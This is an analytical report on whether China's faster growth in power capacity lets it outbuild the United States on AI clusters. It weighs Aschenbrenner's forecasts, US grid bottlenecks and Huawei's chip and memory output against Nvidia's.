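# The argument that China's electricity capacity lets it outbuild the United States on AI

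## 2024: Aschenbrenner's case that power, not chips, would decide who builds most

Since 2024, several writers, companies and officials have argued that electricity will limit how much AI a country can build, and that China will be able to build more than the United States because it adds power plants far faster. Whether China can build more depends on what each country runs out of first, which could be power, chips, money or the will to spend it.

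The dispute involves two measures of electricity. Power capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most that power plants can produce at one moment, and the same unit describes the most that a data centre can draw. Generation, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is what the plants produce over a period. One gigawatt of capacity running at full power all year generates 8.76 TWh, but few plants do that. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum, which is high for nuclear and low for solar. A data centre that draws 1 GW around the clock needs roughly one large reactor, or 4 GW of solar with a 25 percent capacity factor and storage for overnight power. Comparisons of capacity alone therefore overstate how much electricity a country gets from building a lot of solar.

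A cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together on one task, such as training a model. Chips differ in strength, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their rated performance. Spending on chips, buildings and power supply is capital expenditure, or capex. The binding constraint is the input that runs out first, so adding more of any other input does not raise output. If a company has more chips than it can supply with electricity, for example, its binding constraint is power.

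### The cluster table

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and unusually complete version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors. He says OpenAI dismissed him that spring after he sent its board a memo about security. The essay forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at or above human level across most mental work, by about 2027 or 2028, and a contest between the United States and China to get there first. He also set up a hedge fund under the same name and invested in line with his forecasts, which *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, describes as a conflict of interest. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026).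 Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* describes him exploring ways to rebuild it in November.

In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner started from the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and extended the trend of the time. The computing power behind the leading models was growing a little over threefold a year, or tenfold every two years.

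| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 0.01 GW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 GW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US generation |

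The argument depends mostly on the last row, which can be checked with simple arithmetic. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 with cooling, networking and storage. Aschenbrenner allowed for some improvement and used a round 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would therefore draw 100 GW. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 876 TWh, or 20.6 percent of the roughly 4,250 TWh the United States then generated annually.

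The weak point in Aschenbrenner's estimate is that he assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout his table. *AI energy use*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the improvement in chip efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year. Four years at that pace would cut the power needed for 100 million H100-equivalents from 100 GW to about 26. Aschenbrenner doubted that such gains would last, and argued that if they did, builders would use the same power anyway and get more computing out of it. That may be right, but it makes the 100 GW figure a forecast of how much people will want to spend rather than an engineering calculation.

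### Why he ranked power above chips

A cluster needs both chips and power, and Aschenbrenner thought chips were easier to get. A company might wait a year for them, but it would wait longer for power, land, permits and construction. American electricity generation had grown barely 5 percent in a decade. Utilities had just raised their forecast of growth over the next five years from 2.6 to 4.7 percent, but he thought this hardly accounted for AI. There was little spare supply, and existing customers held much of the rest under long contracts. He wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters to get their contracted power. A new nuclear plant took a decade, and permits could delay much simpler projects for as long.

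Chip factories, by contrast, had room to make more AI chips. These probably accounted for less than 10 percent of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer on which Nvidia relies, so AI could grow for some years by displacing phones. Electricity could run short before factory capacity did because a phone's processor is idle most of the time, while the same silicon in a data centre runs near full power day and night.

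Aschenbrenner's ranking of power above chips as the main constraint is less secure than the slogan suggests, because it depends on his judgement of how fast each could grow. Measured against existing capacity, chips run short sooner. A table in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* has AI worldwide using the equivalent of 20 percent of US electricity in 2028 but about 100 percent of TSMC's leading-edge output at 2024 levels. For 2030, the figures are 100 percent of the electricity and four times the chip output. He still ranked power first because TSMC had roughly doubled in five years and was building new factories, while American generation had barely grown. He did expect high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor, and the packaging that joins the two to limit chip output in the near term. He thought both would remain serious bottlenecks, though "easy"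 ones to expand compared with power.

### The step to China

Aschenbrenner turned to China in a later chapter of Situational Awareness, "The Free World Must Prevail". Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning is short:

1. China can make 7-nanometre chips, and these are good enough for AI.
2. What binds the largest clusters is industrial mobilisation, perhaps most of all the 100 GW of power.
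3. Over the previous decade China built about as much new power capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity stayed flat.
4. It is therefore "quite plausible" that China can "simply outbuild the US" on the largest training clusters.

Aschenbrenner defended the premise about chips in the most detail. The 7-nanometre manufacturing process is one generation behind the one TSMC used for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's previous chip, the A100, was a 7-nanometre chip, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on A100s. The Chinese company Huawei was selling a 7-nanometre chip, the Ascend 910B, that performed about as well as an A100 and cost around $17,000. Aschenbrenner estimated that Nvidia's best chip gave two to three times as much performance for the money.

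Aschenbrenner did not think the extra cost would matter much, because manufacturing is a small part of what a data centre costs. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and the chips made up 50 to 60 percent of the price of the data centre. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would add at most a quarter to the cost of the data centre. He thought China could tolerate even a tenfold increase, although at the top of his range that would double the cost of the data centre.

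Aschenbrenner put most of his doubts in footnotes. He called the number of 7-nanometre chips China could produce "a critical open question". He noted that Huawei still depended on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and was surprised that American export controls did not yet cover it. Chinese chips might also do half as much work per watt, so matching the cluster in the last row of his table would take 200 GW. Less efficient chips would make China's power advantage more useful, but they would also use up a good part of it.

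The premise about capacity covers all the generating capacity China built, which supplies steel mills and air conditioners as well as computers. It is evidence that China can build quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the power is spare.

The argument also has a gap, because a country with weaker chips in unknown quantities may run out of chips before it runs out of power, and more power stations would not help it then. Power looked like the binding constraint on the largest American clusters because American companies could get the chips, with a wait of perhaps a year. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that China can make enough chips. Aschenbrenner hedged that premise, seeing "at least a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years.

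### The conditions he attached

Situational Awareness argued that China could compete if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Aschenbrenner thought China would need the algorithms because he credited better ones with at least half of AI progress, and expected American laboratories' lead in them to be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger within a few years. At the lower figure, China would need 10 GW running to match 1 GW in the United States. He expected China to close the gap by espionage, since he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that theft would be trivial. With good security, he wrote, the United States would keep a reasonably comfortable lead. His argument also assumed that the Chinese government would decide to mobilise, which in 2024 it had not done.

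Aschenbrenner also thought the United States had the means to build. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he worked out how to run the 100 GW cluster on American natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania alone were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for just under 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also use the waste heat. He estimated that fueling the cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs drilling three wells a month each could finish in ten months. At the output he gives per well, however, 1,200 wells would supply only about 83 GW of combined-cycle plants. The cluster would need closer to 1,450 wells and a year of drilling, a difference that barely affects his argument. The turbines were the harder part. He put them at about $100 billion, less than a tenth of the price of the cluster,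 and thought combined-cycle plants would take about two years to build.

Aschenbrenner therefore called the American barriers "entirely self-made". He meant the climate commitments of the government and of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with environmental review, utility regulation and transmission line permitting. He wanted Washington to override much of this on national security grounds. He worried at least as much about companies taking their clusters to the Persian Gulf as about China. Given his gas calculation, his conclusion about China looks like a warning of what would happen if Americans chose not to build.

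Aschenbrenner also wrote in a footnote that finding the power would be "a lot easier" if developers could spread a training run over 100 locations. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, examines a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts (MW) of unused capacity. Every site keeps a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of data. The sites then pool their corrections to the model around a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre before starting the next batch. A batch takes about five seconds and the exchange less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

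This is a design on paper, and Epoch expected companies to prefer single large sites as long as they could find them. Nvidia has tested training on a smaller scale between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. If the method works at full size, companies will not have to find 10 GW in one place, which was the problem when Aschenbrenner wrote.

### The forecasts against the clusters of late 2026

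Aschenbrenner's 2026 figures, a million H100-equivalents and 1 GW, have held up well. In late November the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI estimated that it had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, so the whole site needs roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GW. That works out to 1.0 to 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, about the same as Aschenbrenner's 1 kW. The next four sites on Epoch AI's list are also American. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW.

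Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A data centre is also not quite a cluster in Aschenbrenner's sense, because companies run many jobs side by side. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor. So the largest single training run of 2026 may have fallen short of his figure even though the largest site exceeded it.

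The rate of growth tests Aschenbrenner's forecast better than any one site does. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is almost exactly half an order of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September that the record for power had grown more slowly, doubling every ten months. If computing grows 3.3-fold a year and power grows 2.3-fold, efficiency must be improving by about 40 percent a year, which Aschenbrenner's table leaves out. So far he has been right about computing but has overestimated the growth of power, and that error gets bigger with each row of the table.

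Aschenbrenner projected a 10 GW cluster for 2028. The largest site Epoch AI could find under way for that year is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Someone could still start a bigger site and finish it in time, since the fastest builders now need well under two years, but a site four times the size is very unlikely.

The 100 GW cluster of 2030 looks even further off. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. If the power of the largest cluster keeps doubling every ten months, as it has recently, then starting from Colossus 2 it would reach about 35 GW by late 2030, still only a third of Aschenbrenner's figure. All 99 sites in Epoch's database total about 20 GW. Cost is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts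 the cost of the site's first 946 MW of IT power at $35.8 billion, and at that rate 100 GW would cost around $3.8 trillion. Aschenbrenner had assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing would fall by about 35 percent a year while the power it needed stayed the same.

Colossus 2 is also the best test so far of his confidence in gas. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and the 946 MW to June 2026, under sixteen months later. The company met that schedule by putting gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there, which would fit his complaint about self-made barriers. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1,300 MW of generation dedicated to the site, mostly gas and batteries. But he underestimated the queue for equipment. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the makers of large gas turbines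 had sold their output through 2027, and the wait for a new turbine had reached six years.

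## 2025: the "electron gap" and whether power really limits the United States

In August 2025 Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, returned from a tour of China's AI hubs and wrote on X that people there "treated energy availability as a given". The post spread widely, and Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, followed it up with David Fishman, a Shanghai-based electricity consultant. Ma said she was not an energy expert and was passing on what insiders had told her. Fishman went further, saying that China had built so far ahead of demand that it treated data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply", and that idle coal plants could cover any shortfall.

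OpenAI's September policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), introduced the term "electron gap" for the difference between the power capacity China and the United States each add in a year. China had added 429 GW in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. In October, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the White House science office that the United States had added 51 GW that year, and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. He also asked for quicker permits and for tax credits that would cover AI data centres, so OpenAI stood to gain if the comparison alarmed officials.

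Ma reports in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that the company was short of power rather than chips. Without finished buildings that had electricity, the chips would sit idle.

Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the world might soon make more chips than it could turn on, "except for China", according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026). *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that he has also predicted China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. His exception for China is weaker evidence of abundant power than it sounds, because a country with few chips could also turn them all on.

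By September 2026 Chinese state media had adopted the argument too. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, called electricity Washington's "shortest stave", a reference to the idea that a barrel can hold water only up to the height of its shortest stave.

### What the eight-to-one ratio measures

The 429 GW and 51 GW figures are for 2024. Ma's summary dates them to 2023, but the article she translated has the right year. For 2025, China's National Energy Administration reported 543 GW, and *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网, gives 53 GW for the United States. The ratio rose from about eight to one to about ten to one.

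China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for another 1,500 GW of capacity, two-thirds of it renewable, according to Yew and Wen. That exceeds the European Union's total capacity, but the average of 300 GW a year is well below the pace of 2025. Analysts at BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expect China to pass the target easily, adding more than 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times what they expect in the United States.

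Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, so multiplying the 2024 additions by typical capacity factors gives a fairer comparison. The additions below are rounded from each country's official statistics, and the capacity factors are approximate.

| Source | China added (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) | US added (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
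| Solar | 278 | 14% | 39 | 30 | 24% | 7 |
| Wind | 80 | 24% | 19 | 5 | 34% | 2 |
| Coal and gas | 54 | 50% | 27 | 2 | 60% | 1 |
| Hydro | 14 | 38% | 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 88% | 4 | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| Batteries | not counted | – | – | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 430 | 22% | 94 | 48 | 23% | 11 |

The correction cuts both countries' totals by more than three-quarters but barely changes the ratio, because American additions were mostly solar and batteries too. The comparison slightly favors China because its total includes rooftop solar and some dams that only store power, while the American total leaves out small rooftop systems. Even so, the plants China built in one year could generate about 820 TWh annually, close to a fifth of what the United States generates.

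Much of that electricity already has customers. Fishman says China's demand grows every year by more than Germany's total consumption, which is around 500 TWh, or an average of 57 GW. That leaves at most 37 GW of the 94, and some of it replaces coal. The remainder is still large compared with what AI uses. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

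### How much is spare

A grid has to meet demand at its busiest hour, so spare capacity, the dependable capacity left over at that hour, is a better measure than average output. Almost all of a coal plant's capacity counts as dependable, while solar panels contribute none on a winter evening.

Goldman Sachs's analysts forecast in November 2025 that China would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times what they expected the world's data centres to need. They expected America's margin of spare capacity to shrink. Interactive Brokers' *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch* (2025) quotes them as saying that adding renewables or keeping coal plants open longer was "unlikely to reverse the tightening trend in the next few years".

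Fishman told Roytburg that China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, against about 15 percent on American grids. These figures are probably not comparable. Chinese demand peaked at roughly 1,500 GW in the summer of 2025, so even an 80 percent margin would mean 1,200 GW to spare, three times Goldman's forecast. Fishman was presumably counting wind and solar at their full rated capacity, whereas American grid operators count only what they expect to have at the peak.

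Goldman's 400 GW is about 27 percent of that 2025 peak, and it will be a smaller share of the peak in 2030. So China's spare capacity is probably larger than America's relative to peak demand, but nowhere near five times larger. It looks enormous beside AI's needs mainly because the Chinese grid is so big. Neither country could safely give all its spare capacity to data centres, since operators need some of it for breakdowns and heatwaves. On an American grid with a 15 percent margin, they need most of that margin for this purpose.

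Ma also cites an estimate by the investment bank Macquarie that, through 2030, AI will need power equal to 1 to 5 percent of what China added over the past five years, and 50 to 70 percent of what the United States added. If American companies built only as much in the next five years as in the last five, AI would use at least half of it, leaving the rest for factories, electric cars and the replacement of old plants. BloombergNEF similarly forecasts that data centres will make up 38 percent of the growth in American electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, and 6 percent of the growth in China's.

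Macquarie's estimate shows that AI puts little strain on the Chinese power system, but it doesn't show that China will build more AI. A forecast of China's AI demand depends on how many chips the country can get, so a low percentage may reflect scarce chips as much as plentiful power.

### Why American projects wait

American analysts broadly agree that power is slowing data centres down. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Morgan Stanley put the shortfall at 44 GW between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. The United States has the fuel, as Aschenbrenner's gas calculation showed, but it lacks a quick way to turn that fuel into power at a particular site.

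Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study whether nearby lines can carry its output and what upgrades they need. Operators generally take applications in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait for years behind others that may never be built. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* puts the median wait at under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

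By October 2026 the queue held about 2,600 GW of proposed generation and storage, more than twice the existing grid's capacity, according to Goldman figures cited in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026). Many of those projects exist only on paper, so the total is a better measure of the backlog than of how much power is coming.

Data centres must also apply for a grid connection to draw power. S&P Global reports queues of six years or more in key markets. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* attributes part of the delay to cautious planning. Planners assume that everything on a site draws power at once, so they require bigger upgrades, which delay connection.

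Even approved projects can wait years for equipment. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) reports that high-voltage transformers, which factories make to order for each project, have been taking five years or more to arrive. Waits for large gas turbines are about as long. Power lines can take even longer. The International Energy Agency gives four to eight years for a transmission line in a rich country, and Lehane cites one in the Midwest that took 13.

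Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, says manufacturers have not built more factories because they fear a repeat of the 2000s if the AI boom ends. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but the expected demand did not materialize. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and laid off a tenth of its transformer staff.

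The article Ma translated describes utilities as also reluctant to pay for large upgrades in case AI demand disappears. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that big customers hesitate to sign long contracts because they could be stuck with them if much cheaper energy came along. Each party therefore has a reason to wait for the others to commit.

### Ways round the grid

The quickest way round the queue is to generate power on site. Musk's company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days with gas turbines, and Colossus 2 used the same approach on a larger scale. But portable turbines are getting harder to obtain as more developers want them. Horton cites Bloomberg's finding in April 2026 that only a third of the 12 GW of data centre campuses planned for the year was under construction. Equipment shortages are one cause of delay, and local opposition has also held up many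 projects.

Solar panels and batteries are easier to buy. Their supporters propose private networks that are not connected to the public grid. Horton thinks this could work for a 100 MW data centre but not for a site of a gigawatt or more, because a private network of that size needs the same high-voltage transformers as a public one. Batteries also typically run down after a few hours, which is a problem for a site that needs power all night.

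The third option, using less electricity at peak hours, in theory frees the most power. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models a future in which data centre demand grows faster than previously expected. In that scenario, backlogs keep substantial new generation from opening by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants run more to fill the gap. They can do so because many are partly idle outside the busiest hours.

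Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the grid could accommodate 76 GW of new demand if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, with all of the cuts at peak times.

That 0.25 percent equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The most common design standard for data centres allows only 1.6 hours of downtime, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*, and the least demanding one allows about 29. A training run can stop and resume more easily than a bank's database, and OpenAI says it already designs systems to take training runs offline at short notice. But CSIS found that American markets have no established way to reward large customers for cutting demand when power is scarce. Ostrovsky concedes that if cutting demand were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

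Advisers to the US energy secretary suggested another kind of flexibility, which is to send users' requests to data centres in regions where the grid has spare power. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the advisers still saw a need for new gas plants, along with solar, wind and batteries. Shifting demand makes better use of existing plants, but it cannot support indefinite growth.

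### Epoch AI's reply, and what money can buy

In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives the reasoning in the guide that Epoch AI published the following July. American generation stayed flat for decades because demand did. If customers had wanted much more electricity than plants could supply, prices would have risen, but after inflation they have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. Ostrovsky expects supply will "probably" keep up now that demand is rising, even if American AI data centres need 100 GW by 2030.

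The main reason is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. At 9.1 cents per kWh, the average American industrial price in the article Ma translated, the annual bill is about $0.8 billion. OpenAI's Stargate project budgeted $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, a reasonable working life for the chips, that is $10 billion a year. Electricity is then about 7 percent of the total, and tripling its price would raise total costs by only 15 percent.

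Waiting for power costs a data centre owner far more than the electricity itself. If $50 billion of equipment sits idle for a year, the owner loses roughly $10 billion of the equipment's useful life, enough to pay the normal electricity bill for 12 years. Companies therefore accept expensive on-site turbines, and Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* finds that data centre owners will pay more for power than the average existing customer.

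By the same arithmetic, cheap electricity adds little to China's advantage, which lies in how soon a company can get power. *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026), however, argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so the contest comes down to price, which depends on the output and cost of electricity. Subsidised data centres in some Chinese provinces pay about 5.6 cents per kWh, but this saves a gigawatt site only around $0.3 billion a year, or 3 percent of the total cost, before counting the extra power that Chinese chips use.

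Epoch AI's argument is weakest on speed. A rich company can get a turbine or transformer sooner by outbidding others, but for the industry as a whole to get more equipment, manufacturers have to expand, which takes years and requires them to believe the demand will last. Two decades of flat prices are also weak evidence of how supply responds to a sudden surge in demand. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher than a year earlier. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, though some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead.

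Horton and Epoch AI disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly address different decades. Epoch AI is optimistic about the years to 2030, when companies can still rely on idle plants, portable turbines and cuts in demand at peak hours. Horton starts from a forecast of 50 GW of American AI data centres in 2030 and asks what happens if they keep growing tenfold every five years. By 2035 they would need 500 GW, more electricity than all American customers now buy. Workarounds cannot supply that much, and the equipment that could must be ordered years ahead. With a five-year wait, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive at the end of 2031.

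## 2025 and 2026: whether plentiful power can make up for scarce chips

Chinese AI companies can get electricity quickly, but they can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Supporters of the electricity argument think the extra power can make up for the lack of good chips. Where power is cheap and plentiful, a company can install several weak, inefficient chips in place of one good one and pay the larger electricity bill.

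### CloudMatrix 384 and the cost of an operation

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, is the usual example of using plentiful power to make up for scarce chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Nvidia's system links 72 chips in a single rack, while Huawei's links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Each Ascend has about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's chip, but the Huawei system as a whole delivers about 1.7 times as much as Nvidia's. It also uses 4.1 times as much electricity, which the analysts did not think would hold Huawei back, writing that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints".

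Weijin Research, whose article Ma translated, puts the power ratio at 3.9. Both ratios are estimates for whole systems. Weijin's figures imply about 560 kW for Huawei's CloudMatrix and 146 kW for Nvidia's rack. Adding 40 kW to the CloudMatrix figure would raise the ratio to 4.1, and slightly different estimates of the power used by its 6,912 optical transceivers, which carry data between its chips, could account for that much.

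Most of the inefficiency comes from the chip itself. According to figures in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), the 910C performs about half as many operations per joule as Nvidia's B200, roughly what Aschenbrenner had guessed in a footnote.

Weijin also calculated that cheap electricity does not make up for this. The CloudMatrix uses 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while Nvidia's system uses 0.81. For 10²¹ operations, the CloudMatrix needs 519 kWh, which costs $29.10 at the subsidised Chinese rate of 5.6 cents per kWh. Nvidia's system needs 225 kWh, which costs $20.50 at the American industrial average of 9.1 cents. Electricity per operation therefore costs about 1.4 times as much in China, even at a subsidised price, and the Chinese rate would have to fall below 4 cents to match the American cost.

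Cheap power therefore does not fully offset the inefficiency, but the extra cost hardly matters commercially. Electricity is only about 7 percent of the cost of an American AI data centre, so a 40 percent higher electricity bill would add about 3 percent to the total.

The number of chips needed is a bigger problem. Huawei used more than five times as many chips as Nvidia to get 1.7 times the computing, so it takes about three Ascend chips to match one of Nvidia's. Making up for weak chips this way takes more chips as well as more power, so it helps little in a country already short of chips.

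### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei built its early Ascend chips largely from foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Chinese buyers also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung shipped 7 million of these stacks in the month after the United States announced HBM controls in December 2024, before the controls took effect.

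Patel and colleagues forecast that once the foreign memory ran out, Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. Chinese factories could make the processors for more than 5 million. In trade talks, Beijing's negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on TSMC's services or chipmaking machines, which is consistent with memory limiting production more than processors do.

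In 2026 Epoch AI studied Huawei's published roadmap and estimated its output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
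| Total | | 1.5 million |

Half the total depends on Huawei's workaround for slower memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. SemiAnalysis underestimated how far Huawei could adapt because its forecast assumed slower memory was unsuitable for leading models.

Epoch AI then converted the chips to H100-equivalents by their rated speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, because Nvidia's chips are several times as powerful. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei. The least certain part is the smuggling estimate, which counts unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls this highly speculative. The conversion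 also leaves out software, which probably overstates Huawei's total.

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours keeping the export controls, reached a similar answer using a different method in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He started from published estimates of chip production and from Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps, and put Huawei's 2026 computing output at under 3 percent of Nvidia's, or about 4 percent if Huawei made 2 million chips. The SemiAnalysis figure for chips with Chinese HBM is also close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but that agreement is weaker evidence because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory production.

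The gap does not close soon in any of Epoch AI's scenarios. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. It would reach 11 percent if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, but that would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

Even with more memory, Huawei's chips would still be weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold. Huawei's first Ascend chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

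### The power each year's chips need

The estimate below of how much electricity all these chips would use is this report's own, not Epoch AI's. It multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by the power per installed chip that Weijin's figures imply, then adds 20 to 50 percent for cooling and other overheads.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Power per installed chip | 1.5 kW | 2 kW |
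| Power for all the chips | 2.3 GW | 11.8 GW |
| With overheads | 2.7–3.4 GW | 14–18 GW |
| Capacity the home country added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Average output of its 2024 additions | 94 GW | 11 GW |

The Ascend chips Huawei makes in a year need only 3 to 4 percent of the average output of the power plants China added in 2024. After covering growth in other demand, those plants still had up to 37 GW to spare, so Huawei would have to make at least ten times as many chips to use it up.

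Power supply can limit AI growth in the United States. Patel and colleagues attribute roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing to the country. If the same share of Nvidia's chips goes to American data centres, those chips need 10 to 12 GW, which is about the entire average output of the plants the country added in 2024. That estimate is probably low, since the B300 has a power rating 20 percent above the B200's. It also excludes Google's own AI chips and all other new customers. American companies can draw on idle plants, but only for a while.

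China's electricity would matter if Huawei could make enough chips to need it. Huawei is making 1.5 million Ascends, but it would need about 39 million to match Nvidia's 2026 output. Those would draw 70 to 90 GW with overheads. Few countries could add that much capacity in a year, though China perhaps could.

### Whether China can make more

The best reply to these forecasts is that Chinese HBM production could grow faster than outsiders expect. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that by late October the company planned to start regular production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, against about 70 percent at the Korean company SK Hynix.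 Matching SK Hynix's rate would more than double CXMT's output of working chips from the same number of wafers.

A month later, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

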